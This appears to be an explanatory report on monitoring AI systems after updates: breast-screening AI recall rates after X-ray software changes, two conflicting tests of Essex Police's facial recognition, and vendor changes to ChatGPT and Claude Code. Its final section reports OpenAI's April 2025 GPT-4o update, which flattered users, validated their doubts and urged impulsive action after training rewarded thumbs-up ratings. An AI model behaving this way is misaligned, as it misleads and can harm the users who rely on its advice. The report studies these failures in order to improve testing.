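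The upgrades also came at different times. The researchers estimate that one machine got the new software in September 2016, two in February and March 2019, and a fourth in May 2019. The fifth kept the old version throughout the study. So for more than two years, one screening service ran identical machines with different software. The machine upgraded in 2016 supplied about a fifth of the test images. If its recall rate rose from 11% to 31% while the others stayed at 11%, the rate for the whole service would rise only to about 15%, which a manager could easily attribute to chance.

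### Why a small shift in scores triples the recalls

Suppose that women's scores follow a bell curve and that the hospital has set its threshold to recall 5% of them. On a bell curve, this threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above the average. If Φ(z) is the share of the curve below a point z standard deviations above the average, then:

recall rate = 1 − Φ(1.645) = 5.0%

Now an upgrade makes every image look slightly more suspicious to the AI and raises all scores by 0.6 standard deviations. The threshold stays where it was, so it is only 1.045 standard deviations above the new average:

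recall rate = 1 − Φ(1.045) = 14.8%

The rate triples because many women had scores just below the threshold, and a modest increase takes them over it. By the same calculation, the rise from about 11% to 31% on Grampian's machines corresponds to a shift of roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation.

In a batch of 200 women, the hospital would expect 10 recalls and get about 30. Batches vary by chance, but at a true recall rate of 5%, fewer than one in 300 would contain 20 or more recalls. A hospital that investigated every batch with at least 20 would have few false alarms, and it would catch this shift in the first full batch about 98% of the time. It would not need to know which of the women have cancer. Grampian as a whole screens 200 women in about three working days, and a single machine there takes around three weeks. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes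 a proposal to monitor medical AI with limits of this kind, which manufacturers have long used on production lines.

The hospital needs a lower limit too. If an upgrade reduced all scores by 0.6 standard deviations, the AI would recall only two or three women out of 200. It would miss more cancers, though a busy department might welcome having fewer recalls.

A fall in sensitivity takes far longer to measure directly. Those 200 women have one or two detectable cancers between them. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers. At Grampian's rate, collecting 150 would take about a year across the service and about five years on one machine. Cancers that the AI and the readers all miss may not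 appear until the next screening round. EDITH, a British trial of screening AI with 660,000 women, will therefore follow participants for four years after their screening episode, according to the University of Warwick.

For the same reason, the hospital should plot the rate for each machine separately. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) compared monitoring each site separately with pooling all the sites' outputs, in a simulation that used real breast images and a model that predicts whether a tumour will disappear with treatment. Separate monitoring detected drift better, with a gain of between 1.4% and 10.3% on a measure that penalises both missed drift and false alarms.

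### Google's system in London

Kelly and colleagues tested Google's screening AI in the NHS in two stages. The first stage used past mammograms of 115,973 women from five screening services, mostly from about 2016. The researchers counted every cancer found within 39 months, including interval cancers and those found at the next screen. Counting these later cancers makes sensitivity look low for both the AI and the human readers. The AI flagged 54.1% of the cancers and the first human reader flagged 43.7%. The AI's specificity was 94.3%, compared with the reader's 95.2%, a difference well within the margin the researchers had agreed beforehand.

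The researchers then ran a silent trial on 9,266 live cases at 12 London sites between November 2023 and February 2024. The sites belonged to two screening services, and the researchers used the older data to set a threshold for each. After about two weeks, they compared the recall rates.

| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
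| AI, after the reset | 6.7% | 10% |
| First reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The researchers wanted the AI's rate to be at most two percentage points above the first reader's. Raising the thresholds brought service 1 to exactly that limit, but at service 2 the AI was still more than five points above the reader. With the same definition of cancer, the AUROC was 0.98 in both the past and the live data, so the AI still ranked women well by likelihood of cancer, and the fault was in the threshold, as in Grampian.

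In the past data, the AI had already recalled 6.3% of the 77,840 women imaged on the old Lorad Selenia but 10.9% of the 4,692 imaged on the newer Selenia Dimensions. The Grampian study involved the same two Hologic models, with a different company's AI. The newer machine had supplied only 4% of the test cases, so it barely affected the overall recall rate of 6.5%. A hospital with Selenia Dimensions machines would have learned more from the result for those 4,692 women than from the results for the other 111,000. The machines were probably not the whole cause, however. Kelly and colleagues point out that the human readers had also become more specific since 2016 and that the mix of cases had changed.

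The team watched recall rates because it had no cancer outcomes yet. The rates varied considerably from week to week, so a shift much smaller than the one in the worked example could be mistaken for random variation. Comparing the AI with the first reader helps because both assess the same women's X-rays. If both recall more women, the group being screened may have changed, but if only the AI does, as happened in Grampian, a change in the images is the more likely cause.

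A hospital can also compare its whole distribution of scores with a reference distribution, instead of just counting the scores above the threshold. Aguilar, Pacilè and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening*, did this for a product of their own company, Therapixel, at each of four American centres, using 36,581 records in total. The average correlations with the reference were between 0.975 and 0.998, which they took to mean that the AI was behaving as expected. Nothing seems to have gone wrong at any of the centres, so the study doesn't show how quickly the method would catch a real fault.

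### What a new threshold costs

In the Grampian test group of 45,444 women, the higher thresholds avoided many recalls but missed some cancers:

| | Mia, preset threshold | Mia, local thresholds | First reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 21,929 | 5,896 | 2,446 |
| Recall rate | 48.3% | 13.0% | 5.4% |
| Cancers flagged, of 303 | 298 | 277 | 261 |
| PPV | 1.4% | 4.7% | 10.7% |

Using the local thresholds avoided 16,033 recalls but caused the AI to miss 21 more cancers, about one for every 760 recalls avoided. Most screening services would accept this trade-off because they could not re-examine half of the women they screen. A human reader might also still catch the cancers the AI missed.

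Mia's recall rate remained more than twice the first reader's, largely because Kheiron chose thresholds that made sensitivity and specificity equal. More than 99% of screened women have no cancer that screening can find, so the recall rate is almost the same as the share of these women whom Mia wrongly flags. A specificity of about 88% therefore means a recall rate of 12% or 13%. Kheiron could have aimed for a recall rate of 5%, but Mia would then have missed more cancers. Choosing a threshold means deciding how many false alarms to accept for each cancer found, and Kheiron used a formula to make that decision.

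Recalibration also needs local cancer cases, which are scarce just after an upgrade. The Grampian researchers had too few from the new software version, so they had to give Kheiron 35 more cases from the machine that had switched first. They doubt that many screening centres have enough data or expertise to recalibrate the AI themselves.

### When a new threshold is not enough

A new threshold changes how many women the AI flags, but it cannot improve the order in which the AI ranks them. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) found a machine on which the ranking was poor. They ran iCAD's ProFound AI, which gives scores from 0 to 100, on 22,673 past mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three makes of machine. They looked for the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. It was 23 for all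 machines together, and they then repeated the search for each machine.

| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 |
| Flagged at the shared threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity at 23 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Machine's own best threshold | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Flagged at that threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Sensitivity at that threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |
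| Radiologists' sensitivity | 83.8% | 95.2% | 94.3% |

With a separate threshold for each machine, the AI flagged 12.7% of mammograms overall, down from 18.6%, and found two more cancers. It gave low scores to nearly all mammograms from the Philips machine, including those that showed cancer. With the shared threshold, it missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on that machine, and with the machine's own threshold it still missed eight. Blum and colleagues suspect that iCAD had trained the AI on too few Philips images, and they suggest that a programme may have to stop using an AI on such a machine. The AI's licence covered all three makes, and neither the programme nor its radiologists had known about the difference.

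The Philips machine's images included only 35 cancers, two of them interval cancers, so the AI's true sensitivity on that machine could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. The researchers also chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms, which makes the machine-specific results look somewhat better than they would be on new ones. Separate thresholds also carry a risk, because a score of 25 now means "recall" on one machine and "clear" on another, and the same radiologists read images from both.

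Software upgrades can also disturb the ranking. In *The impact of updated imaging software*, Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025) examined an upgrade to ultrasound software that measures how stiff a breast lump is. They trained several models on measurements from the old version, then tested them on 385 patients whom a doctor had measured with both versions. With the new software, the AUROC rose from 0.90 to 0.94 for one model and from 0.87 to 0.93 for another, but fell from 0.89 to 0.85 for a third. All three had the same training data, so an operator could hardly have predicted which one would get worse.

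### When the vendor updates the AI

An update to the AI can improve its average performance and still change the result for many individual women. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara, a widely studied screening AI, on the same 117,709 examinations from two Norwegian centres. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, where 10 means high risk.

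| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All examinations with a score of 10 | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Screen-detected cancers with a score of 10, of 737 | 642 | 689 |
| Interval cancers with a score of 10, of 200 | 90 | 89 |

The new version was clearly better on the cancers that radiologists had found. It raised 58 of them to the top score of 10 and lowered 11 from 10, including three that both radiologists had thought at least moderately suspicious. Among interval cancers, where an AI could add most to human reading, it raised 23 to a score of 10 and lowered 24 from 10. It also gave the top score to more of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, 31.4% compared with 25.2% for the old version.

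Monitoring output rates would have revealed almost none of this. In a batch of 200 women, the new version gives about one more score of 10 than the old one, although 116 of the 937 cancers crossed the threshold in one direction or the other. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) similarly cautions that monitoring without labels can miss changes that a single summary score does not reflect.

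A hospital can see such changes before switching versions by running both versions on stored mammograms with known outcomes, as Larsen and colleagues did. Some developers already retest this way. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes a mammography AI whose developer updated it in the 9th and 15th months of live monitoring and retested its accuracy after each update. But a test on stored images would not have caught the Grampian problem, because those images were made with the X-ray machines' old software.

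### Who needs to hear about an upgrade

In England, the government's *Guidance notes for equipment evaluation and protocol for user evaluation* (updated November 2025) requires suppliers of X-ray machines to inform NHS England and the national centre for mammography physics of any change that can affect image quality, radiation dose or safety, including relevant software upgrades. It does not mention the vendors of AI that reads the images.

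The checks that follow might not catch the problem either. When new or upgraded equipment needs a practical evaluation, human readers grade the images of at least 100 women from excellent to poor. Grampian's readers performed as well after the software upgrade as before it, so they might well have passed the upgrade. A screening centre could run the same 100 women's images through its AI at almost no extra cost. In the worked example, the centre would get about 15 recalls instead of the expected five. The centre could also upgrade one machine first and compare its recall rate with the others' for a few weeks.

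The AI vendor needs to know about an upgrade to the X-ray machines because the vendor usually sets the thresholds. Radiologists need to know because the scores may have changed meaning. International guidelines on radiology AI now cite the Grampian results. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* concludes that buyers get one version of an AI, calibrated for particular hardware, and that the AI and the hardware are both likely to change before the contract ends.

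Even a hospital that knows about this problem may be unable to recalibrate the AI before using it. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the Grampian team's live use of Mia in 2023. The team paused all changes to the X-ray machines for the length of the study, about seven months, but the machines' software had already been updated to version 1.10, and Mia from version 2 to version 3. Kheiron recommended recalibrating before the start. The team had neither the time nor the necessary approvals, so it used thresholds derived from the old images. Mia flagged 14.6% of 10,889 women for recall, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study. Chance alone would rarely produce that difference among so many women, but de Vries and colleagues could not tell whether the machine software or ordinary variation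 in recall rates was responsible.

The extra recalls did little harm because the team used Mia to double-check women whom the human readers had already cleared, and senior readers reviewed each of the 1,345 women it flagged. They dismissed 96% of these flags, mostly in under a minute, and recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer. A larger fault, unrelated to thresholds, was an old software error that logged staff out after 30 minutes of inactivity. As a result, the images of 4,992 women, 29% of those eligible, never reached Mia.

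## Two tests of the same facial recognition software in Essex

Two independent teams tested the facial recognition software used by Essex Police, a force in south-east England. Both reported results at the force's threshold. One team used the force's cameras and found that the software recognised 51% of the people it was meant to find. The other team did not use the force's cameras and found that it recognised 89%.

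In live facial recognition, police point cameras at a busy street, usually from a parked van. Software picks out each passing face and compares it with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police are looking for. It gives each comparison a similarity score and raises an alert if the best score reaches a threshold. An operator then compares the two pictures and decides whether to send an officer to speak to the person.

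Testers measure the software's sensitivity to watchlisted passers-by and its false alert rate, which is the share of other passers-by who trigger an alert.

The false alert rate depends on the length of the watchlist. If a single comparison with the wrong face has a chance f of reaching the threshold, and the watchlist has N faces, then:

false alert rate = 1 − (1 − f)^N ≈ N × f

The approximation holds while the rate is small, so a watchlist ten times as long produces about ten times as many false alerts. Sensitivity hardly changes, because a wanted person's score against their own photograph does not depend on how many other photographs are on the list.

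### What the force knew when it bought the software

In 2024, Essex Police chose a system from Digital Barriers that uses algorithms from Corsight AI, an Israeli firm. In *Equality impact assessment*, Jennings (2026), the senior officer who authorises deployments, sets out the evidence the force had. The supplier had passed on results from two US government tests in 2022. In the Department of Homeland Security's test, Corsight's software identified 99.8% of people. The other test, by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared how often algorithms wrongly matched photographs of different people. At a threshold that produced one false match per 1,000 comparisons for White men, the rate was one in 909 for Black women and one in 2,000 for White women.

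The NIST figures describe a setting that no police force could use on a street, because with one false match per 1,000 comparisons and a watchlist of 2,000 faces, the formula gives a false alert for about 86% of passers-by. The figures may also be doubtful. According to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, NIST held no information to support the accuracy figures that Corsight cited, or Corsight's claim to have essentially the least biased algorithm.

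In an earlier version of its assessment, the force said it would set the threshold at "0.6 or above" to treat ethnic groups equally. Campaigners pointed out in Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* that this number came from a test of NeoFace, an NEC algorithm that the force does not use. A score of 0.6 can mean different things in different algorithms.

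The force ran its own acceptance test over two days in July 2024, using police officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities. The system raised no false alerts at a threshold of 45, and the force chose 55 to be cautious. But by the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 passes without a false alert to show that the false alert rate is below one in 1,000, the limit suggested in national police guidance.

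The campaign group Big Brother Watch later accused the force of taking the company's claims at face value and deploying a system "they had not even tested". That is an overstatement, given the trial in July, but the published account of that trial gives no figure for how many wanted people the system would find in a crowd.

### From first use to the pause

The force began regular deployments in August 2024. It then commissioned a study from the University of Cambridge and, on the Home Office's recommendation, another from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute. The force stopped using the system on 26 August 2025.

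The force has given two reasons for the pause. Jennings links its date to three false alerts in nine days, while Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition*, a summary of the testing, says the force paused after receiving the Cambridge results. Both may have contributed. The public learned of the pause almost seven months later from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. The ICO said in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that the force had identified "potential accuracy and bias risks".

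Both studies came out in March 2026, and deployments resumed in April. By then, Kent Police had begun to draw on the same evidence. Its own assessment (Kent Police, 2026) lists the 2022 results from Corsight's supplier, a review of one of Essex's false alerts, and the Cambridge study.

### The two tests side by side

Both teams used a seeded test, in which testers put people's photographs on a watchlist and have those people walk past the cameras. Because the testers know who walked past and when, they can count misses as well as alerts.

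In February 2025, Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of Cambridge had 188 actors walk past the cameras on the force's vans in Chelmsford during a live deployment, a test they describe in *Live Facial Recognition: Accuracy, Watchlists, and Deterrence* (2026). For its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the National Physical Laboratory ran Corsight's software on existing video, which the Metropolitan Police had collected in the summer of 2022 to evaluate NEC's algorithm. The video showed 401 participants, drawn from actors' agencies and police cadets, mixing with crowds at four deployments in London and one in Cardiff.

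| | Cambridge | NPL |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 188 | 401 |
| Video | Live, from Essex's vans | Recorded in 2022 in London and Cardiff |
| Season and light | February | July and August, all days bright and sunny |
| Threshold | 55 | 55 |
| Participants correctly identified | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| Men and women | Men identified more often | 90% and 88%, not statistically significant |
| Black and White participants | About 10 points higher for Black participants, statistically significant | 91% and 88%, not statistically significant |

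NPL used a watchlist of 180,000 faces, far longer than any police force uses on the street, so that false alerts would be common enough to study. It then divided the false alert rate by 10 and by 100 to estimate the rates for watchlists of 18,000 and 1,800 faces, which came to one false alert per 5,700 people and one per 57,000. Essex's watchlists have averaged about 2,000 faces.

The length of the watchlist cannot explain the gap in sensitivity, because sensitivity barely depends on it. If anything, a longer list makes the task slightly harder, and NPL's was very long. Chance cannot explain the gap either. With 188 people passing once each, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, and the two results differ by almost 39 points.

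Filming conditions are a more likely cause. Even across NPL's five sunny days, sensitivity ranged from 84% to 93%, too wide a range to be due to chance alone, although the mix of participants also varied daily. Winter light in Chelmsford could easily have made the task harder.

Essex's cameras may also have captured smaller faces. Essex Police (2026) notes in its deployment procedure that facial recognition typically needs at least 100 pixels between a person's eyes, but according to Jennings, the force's system was set to attempt a match once a face reached a resolution of 50 pixels. Faces grow larger as people approach the camera, so this was a minimum rather than the usual size, but the software may never have had a good picture of people who turned off early or passed at a distance.

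NPL's participants were also unusually easy to recognise. The testers asked them to walk normally, but not to look down at their phones while approaching the camera or bunch together in one large group. The testers compared each person with a front-facing photograph taken in even light that day. A real watchlist can include pictures that are several years old or supplied by a missing child's family. NPL says it measured accuracy for faces the system could process, not how often people in a crowd hide their faces, by accident or on purpose.

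For Essex, the Cambridge test was much closer to an operational test than NPL's evaluation was, because it used the force's cameras and vans in a town where the force works. Corsight AI presented NPL's evaluation as one "specifically designed to reflect operational policing conditions", which is partly fair because the streets and crowds were real. An Essex officer estimating what share of wanted people the system will find should start from 51%, and treat 89% as what the software can do with good video and recent photographs.

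NPL could settle the cause by running its copy of the software on the Chelmsford video. If it still got about 51%, the difference would lie in the video and photographs, not in the software's version or settings. ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) record that in November 2025 the committee, which advises Essex's public services on data projects, similarly recommended that the force bring both teams together to explain why their results differed, and plan regular tests suited to the people of Essex.

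### Did the software treat ethnic groups differently?

The Cambridge researchers found that the system was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than other participants. Bland told Wilding and Booth (*Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*) that a wanted person who passes the cameras is therefore more likely to be identified if they are Black, and that this deserves further investigation. NPL found differences in the same direction but judged them not statistically significant. Essex Police concluded that a threshold of 55 is equitable.

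The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because poor conditions can widen a small gap between groups. In NPL's test, the software found 90.8% of Black participants and 87.6% of White ones. If the scores of correct matches follow a bell curve, the threshold was 1.33 standard deviations below the average score for Black participants and 1.16 below the average for White ones, a difference of about 0.17. When the software finds only half of the people, the threshold is in the middle of the curve, where many more scores are close to it. The same difference in scores then produces a gap of about seven points, not far from the ten that Cambridge found.

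NPL's own figures also give some reason for doubt. NPL compared all six combinations of sex and ethnicity at once and found no significant variation. But the widest gap, between Black men (94.3%) and White men (86.5%), is about three times its standard error, which chance would seldom produce if these were the only two groups compared. With 15 possible pairs, the widest gap will often look large by chance, so this one is a reason to test again but doesn't prove bias.

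False alerts matter more to the public, because they can lead an officer to stop the wrong person. Essex Police says neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. But Wilding and Booth report that four of the six people the system misidentified in the Cambridge study were Black, although only one in four participants was. If ethnicity made no difference, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. The Cambridge researchers thought the disparity was "unlikely to be due to chance alone".

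At a threshold of 55, NPL had even less evidence, with seven false alerts involving three people, two of them Black and one Asian. At 50 there were 21 false alerts and a clear difference between groups. The rate with the full watchlist was 1.7% for Black participants, 0.2% for Asian participants and zero for White participants. Raising the threshold to 55 removed most of the false alerts, and therefore most of the evidence about who receives them. "Not statistically significant" here means that the test was too small to show whether the groups' rates differ.

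### What the force's own log could show

By February 2026, according to Jennings, the force had logged 76 deployments, 2,586,230 faces, 350 correct alerts, four false alerts and 120 arrests. About 99% of alerts were therefore correct, an excellent PPV. The log did not count wanted people who walked past unnoticed.

The same log is compatible with both test results:

| | If sensitivity is 89% | If sensitivity is 51% |
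|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 350 | 350 |
| False alerts | 4 | 4 |
| PPV | 99% | 99% |
| Wanted people who passed the cameras | about 390 | about 690 |
| Wanted people missed | about 40 | about 340 |

However long the force keeps an alert log, it cannot use the log to distinguish between these cases or to tell whether the system misses more people from one ethnic group than another. The force examined its past alerts, interventions and arrests and found no demographic disparity. But all of these start with an alert, and the force does not routinely record the ethnic composition of its watchlists, so it has nothing to compare the alerts with.

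Before the Cambridge test, the force had a sign that the system might be missing people on the watchlist. On 19 October 2024 in Southend, the system raised five alerts, one of them false. Staff investigated the false alert by replaying the video with the same watchlist at a lower threshold of 40. The system found four more possible matches, which staff could not confirm. If all four were correct, the live system had found four of at least eight wanted people, a sensitivity of no more than 50%. Eight people are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result should have prompted a larger test. According to Jennings, the force concluded from the replay that nothing was wrong with the software, and kept the threshold at 55.

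Such a replay has to happen quickly, because the force deletes each watchlist within 24 hours and the video within 31 days, unless it documents a reason to keep them for an evaluation. These deletions protect the public's privacy, but they also prevent anyone from searching for misses later.

Including a few volunteers in every deployment would avoid the problem, because the force could use their photographs with consent. If ten staff members had walked past the cameras at each of the first five deployments, the system would have recognised about 45 out of 50 at NPL's sensitivity and about 25 at Cambridge's. The force could have distinguished between the two sensitivities within weeks of starting.

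### Are four false alerts fewer than expected?

At NPL's headline rate of one false alert per 5,700 people, 2,586,230 faces would produce about 454 false alerts, but the force logged four. The two figures may not measure the same thing, so the difference alone doesn't show that the system works a hundred times better on the street.

The threshold was 55 in both cases. The headline rate assumes a watchlist of 18,000 faces, but Essex used about 2,000. Dividing by nine to account for the shorter list reduces the expected number to about 50.

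The false alert counts are harder to reconcile. NPL counted every false alert. Essex Police defines a false alert the same way on its website, including those that the operator rejects after comparing the pictures, but its records may be less complete. Jennings describes officers stopping or approaching someone in at least three of the four logged cases. If operators dismissed other alerts on the screen without logging them as false, the true number would be higher.

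The website's entries for 16 recent deployments list 145 alerts, all of which the force counts as correct. Only 118 led to an intervention, and it is again unclear how anyone confirmed who the person was in the other 27 cases. One entry records an incorrect intervention but no incorrect alert, perhaps because officers stopped the wrong passer-by after a correct match.

The number of faces is also uncertain. NPL counted each walk past the cameras once, even if both cameras filmed it, whereas a police system may count one person several times. Essex's totals vary enough to suggest this kind of problem. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* gives 383,356 match attempts for the first 38 deployments, or about 10,000 each. The later deployments up to the pause must have averaged more than 55,000. The force's website gives a total of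 "more than 108,000 faces" for 76 deployments, which is lower than the number of match attempts reported for the first 38.

Finally, NPL's estimate is imprecise because it rests on seven false alerts to three people. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about two and a half times the measured rate, which would mean up to roughly 120 false alerts in Essex. None of the three was White, and most people in Essex are, so the rate there may well be lower than among NPL's participants. Four false alerts are therefore compatible with NPL's result. The log suggests that false alerts are rare, but it cannot show that the system performs better than it did in the test.

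### Changes after the tests

The four false alerts helped the force find faults. It traced the one in October 2024 to a thumbnail image on the watchlist, and Corsight reconfigured the software to reject such pictures. But in August 2025 the system accepted another tiny image and raised a false alert. Five days later it wrongly matched a picture of reasonable quality, with a score of 55.19, just over the threshold. In the fourth case it matched a passer-by to a missing child photographed from the side, with a score of 75.46. On its website, the force blames poor images for all four alerts, but according to Jennings the last image was a large file, well above the recommended size, and the two people looked very similar. The threshold would have had to exceed 75.46 to prevent that alert.

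The force then raised the minimum size for watchlist faces to 100 pixels and for live faces from 50 to 60. Corsight says it has also changed the algorithm to reduce the disparity that Cambridge found. Any of these changes could alter sensitivity. For example, the new minimum for live faces should prevent some false alerts, but the system may now miss people who never come close to the camera. The Cambridge test took place before these changes, and NPL used video from other forces' cameras, so neither test measured the system that the force started using again in April 2026.

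Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports the company's figures for 22 deployments since then, with 353,000 faces, 173 alerts and no false matches. That is one alert for every 2,000 faces, compared with one for every 7,300 before the pause. The software may have become better at finding people, the watchlists may have included more people likely to be nearby, or the larger minimum size may have reduced the number of faces counted. Another seeded test in Chelmsford would show which of these explains the change.

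### Who decides on the threshold

The Cambridge researchers recommended lowering the threshold, since the system was missing half of the people it should have found and raising hardly any false alerts. Essex Police consulted Paul Taylor, the national police chief scientific adviser, who advised against setting it above 55, because the system would miss more dangerous offenders, and against setting it below 50 except in special circumstances. The force could lower it to 51, but Taylor thought finding 1.7% more people was not necessarily worth a 0.23% increase in false alerts.

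These figures match NPL's results for the watchlist of 180,000. With Essex's watchlist of 2,000, false alerts would increase by about a ninetieth as much, or roughly one more for every 39,000 passers-by. The benefit would probably be larger than 1.7 points, because in conditions like those in Chelmsford more of the correct scores lie just below the threshold. On the bell curve above, it would be about four points. The case for a lower threshold is therefore stronger than it appears from Taylor's figures.

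The case against a threshold of 50 is that the extra false alerts would affect Black women more than White women. With a watchlist of 1,800 faces, NPL expects one false alert at that threshold for about every 3,700 Black women who pass. It recorded none for White women, even with the full watchlist. NPL still considers the setting equitable because the rate for Black women is below one in 1,000, though a Black woman whom officers stop by mistake might disagree. Essex Police kept the threshold at 55.

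Police chiefs faced a similar choice over a different tool. It searches the Police National Database, a UK-wide store of police records that includes custody photographs. An officer enters a picture of a suspect, such as a security camera image, and the tool returns possible matches. NPL tested the tool's algorithm, made by the German company Cognitec. At a low threshold, the algorithm wrongly returned a match in 0.04% of searches for White people who were not in the database, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

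In December 2025, the Guardian and Liberty Investigates, a British investigative newsroom, reported that the National Police Chiefs' Council had responded to these findings by ordering a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

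That fall does not show how many useful leads the police lost, because a higher threshold removes some correct matches as well as some wrong ones. To judge the change, the forces would have needed to check how many of the lost matches were correct. Counting leads made the stricter setting look like a failure, even though its purpose was to remove wrong matches.

Such mistakes can have serious consequences. Wilding and Booth report that police arrested a man for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. Software for searching stored photographs had confused him with another man of South Asian heritage.

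The Home Office said it took NPL's findings seriously and had bought a new algorithm that showed no statistically significant bias in independent tests. It also defends live facial recognition by citing more than 1,300 arrests in London between January 2024 and September 2025, and plans to increase the number of camera vans from 10 to 50. Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch told Wilding and Booth that experimental, untested or potentially biased surveillance "has no place on our streets". The number of arrests shows that the cameras find wanted people but, like the Essex log, leaves out everyone they missed.

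## Updates to ChatGPT and Claude Code that passed the developers' tests

Essex Police knew when it changed the settings of its facial recognition system and what it changed, but customers of a hosted AI model may not know when or how the vendor has changed it. A hosted model runs on the vendor's servers, and customers reach it over the internet, either through a finished product such as ChatGPT or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. The vendor can change the answers customers get even when nothing changes on the customers' side.

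A vendor can change an AI product after release in several ways. It can replace the weights, the billions of numbers that a model learned in training, with a newly trained set or a compressed one that is cheaper to run. It can change the serving software that spreads requests over many processors. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites bugs in Anthropic's serving infrastructure in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A vendor can also change default settings, such as how long a model reasons before it answers, or the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. The chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with a faulty system prompt three times in 2025. Its developer, xAI, blamed two incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

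Updates can come daily. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) for Claude Code, its programming tool, lists releases on 17 and 18 April. A customer's acceptance test covers only the version running on the day of the test.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It was clearly more sycophantic, or too agreeable, than the previous one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that, as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

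OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. This signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

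Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which put fixed sets of questions to the model on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. In an A/B test, a small number of users got the new version and seemed to like it. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, and some felt it was slightly off. But nobody had told them to look for flattery, and none of the release tests measured it, although OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discourage it.

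OpenAI released the update despite the staff's unease because users in the A/B test had responded well. Their response was weak evidence because the test counted thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and the training had rewarded the model for getting them. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval, even if its advice is bad.

By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

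OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It said it would let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results look good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It has since tried building tests from live conversations. The company had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it promised to announce even subtle updates in future.

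### Three changes to Claude Code

In Claude Code, Anthropic's Claude models read and edit a customer's files and run commands. In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

| | Lower reasoning effort | Caching bug | Instruction to be brief |
|---|---|---|---|
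| In effect | 4 March to 7 April | 26 March to 10 April | 16 to 20 April |
| Models affected | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |
| Purpose | Shorter waits | Faster return to idle sessions | Less wordy output |
| Effect | Less reasoning before answers | Loss of earlier reasoning | 3% drop on one evaluation |

Anthropic made the first change, setting the default to "medium", because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long at "high" that the screen seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits for most tasks. Anthropic had therefore measured the loss but misjudged how much it would matter to users. It announced the change in a dialog box and made the setting easier to see in later versions, but most people stayed on medium.

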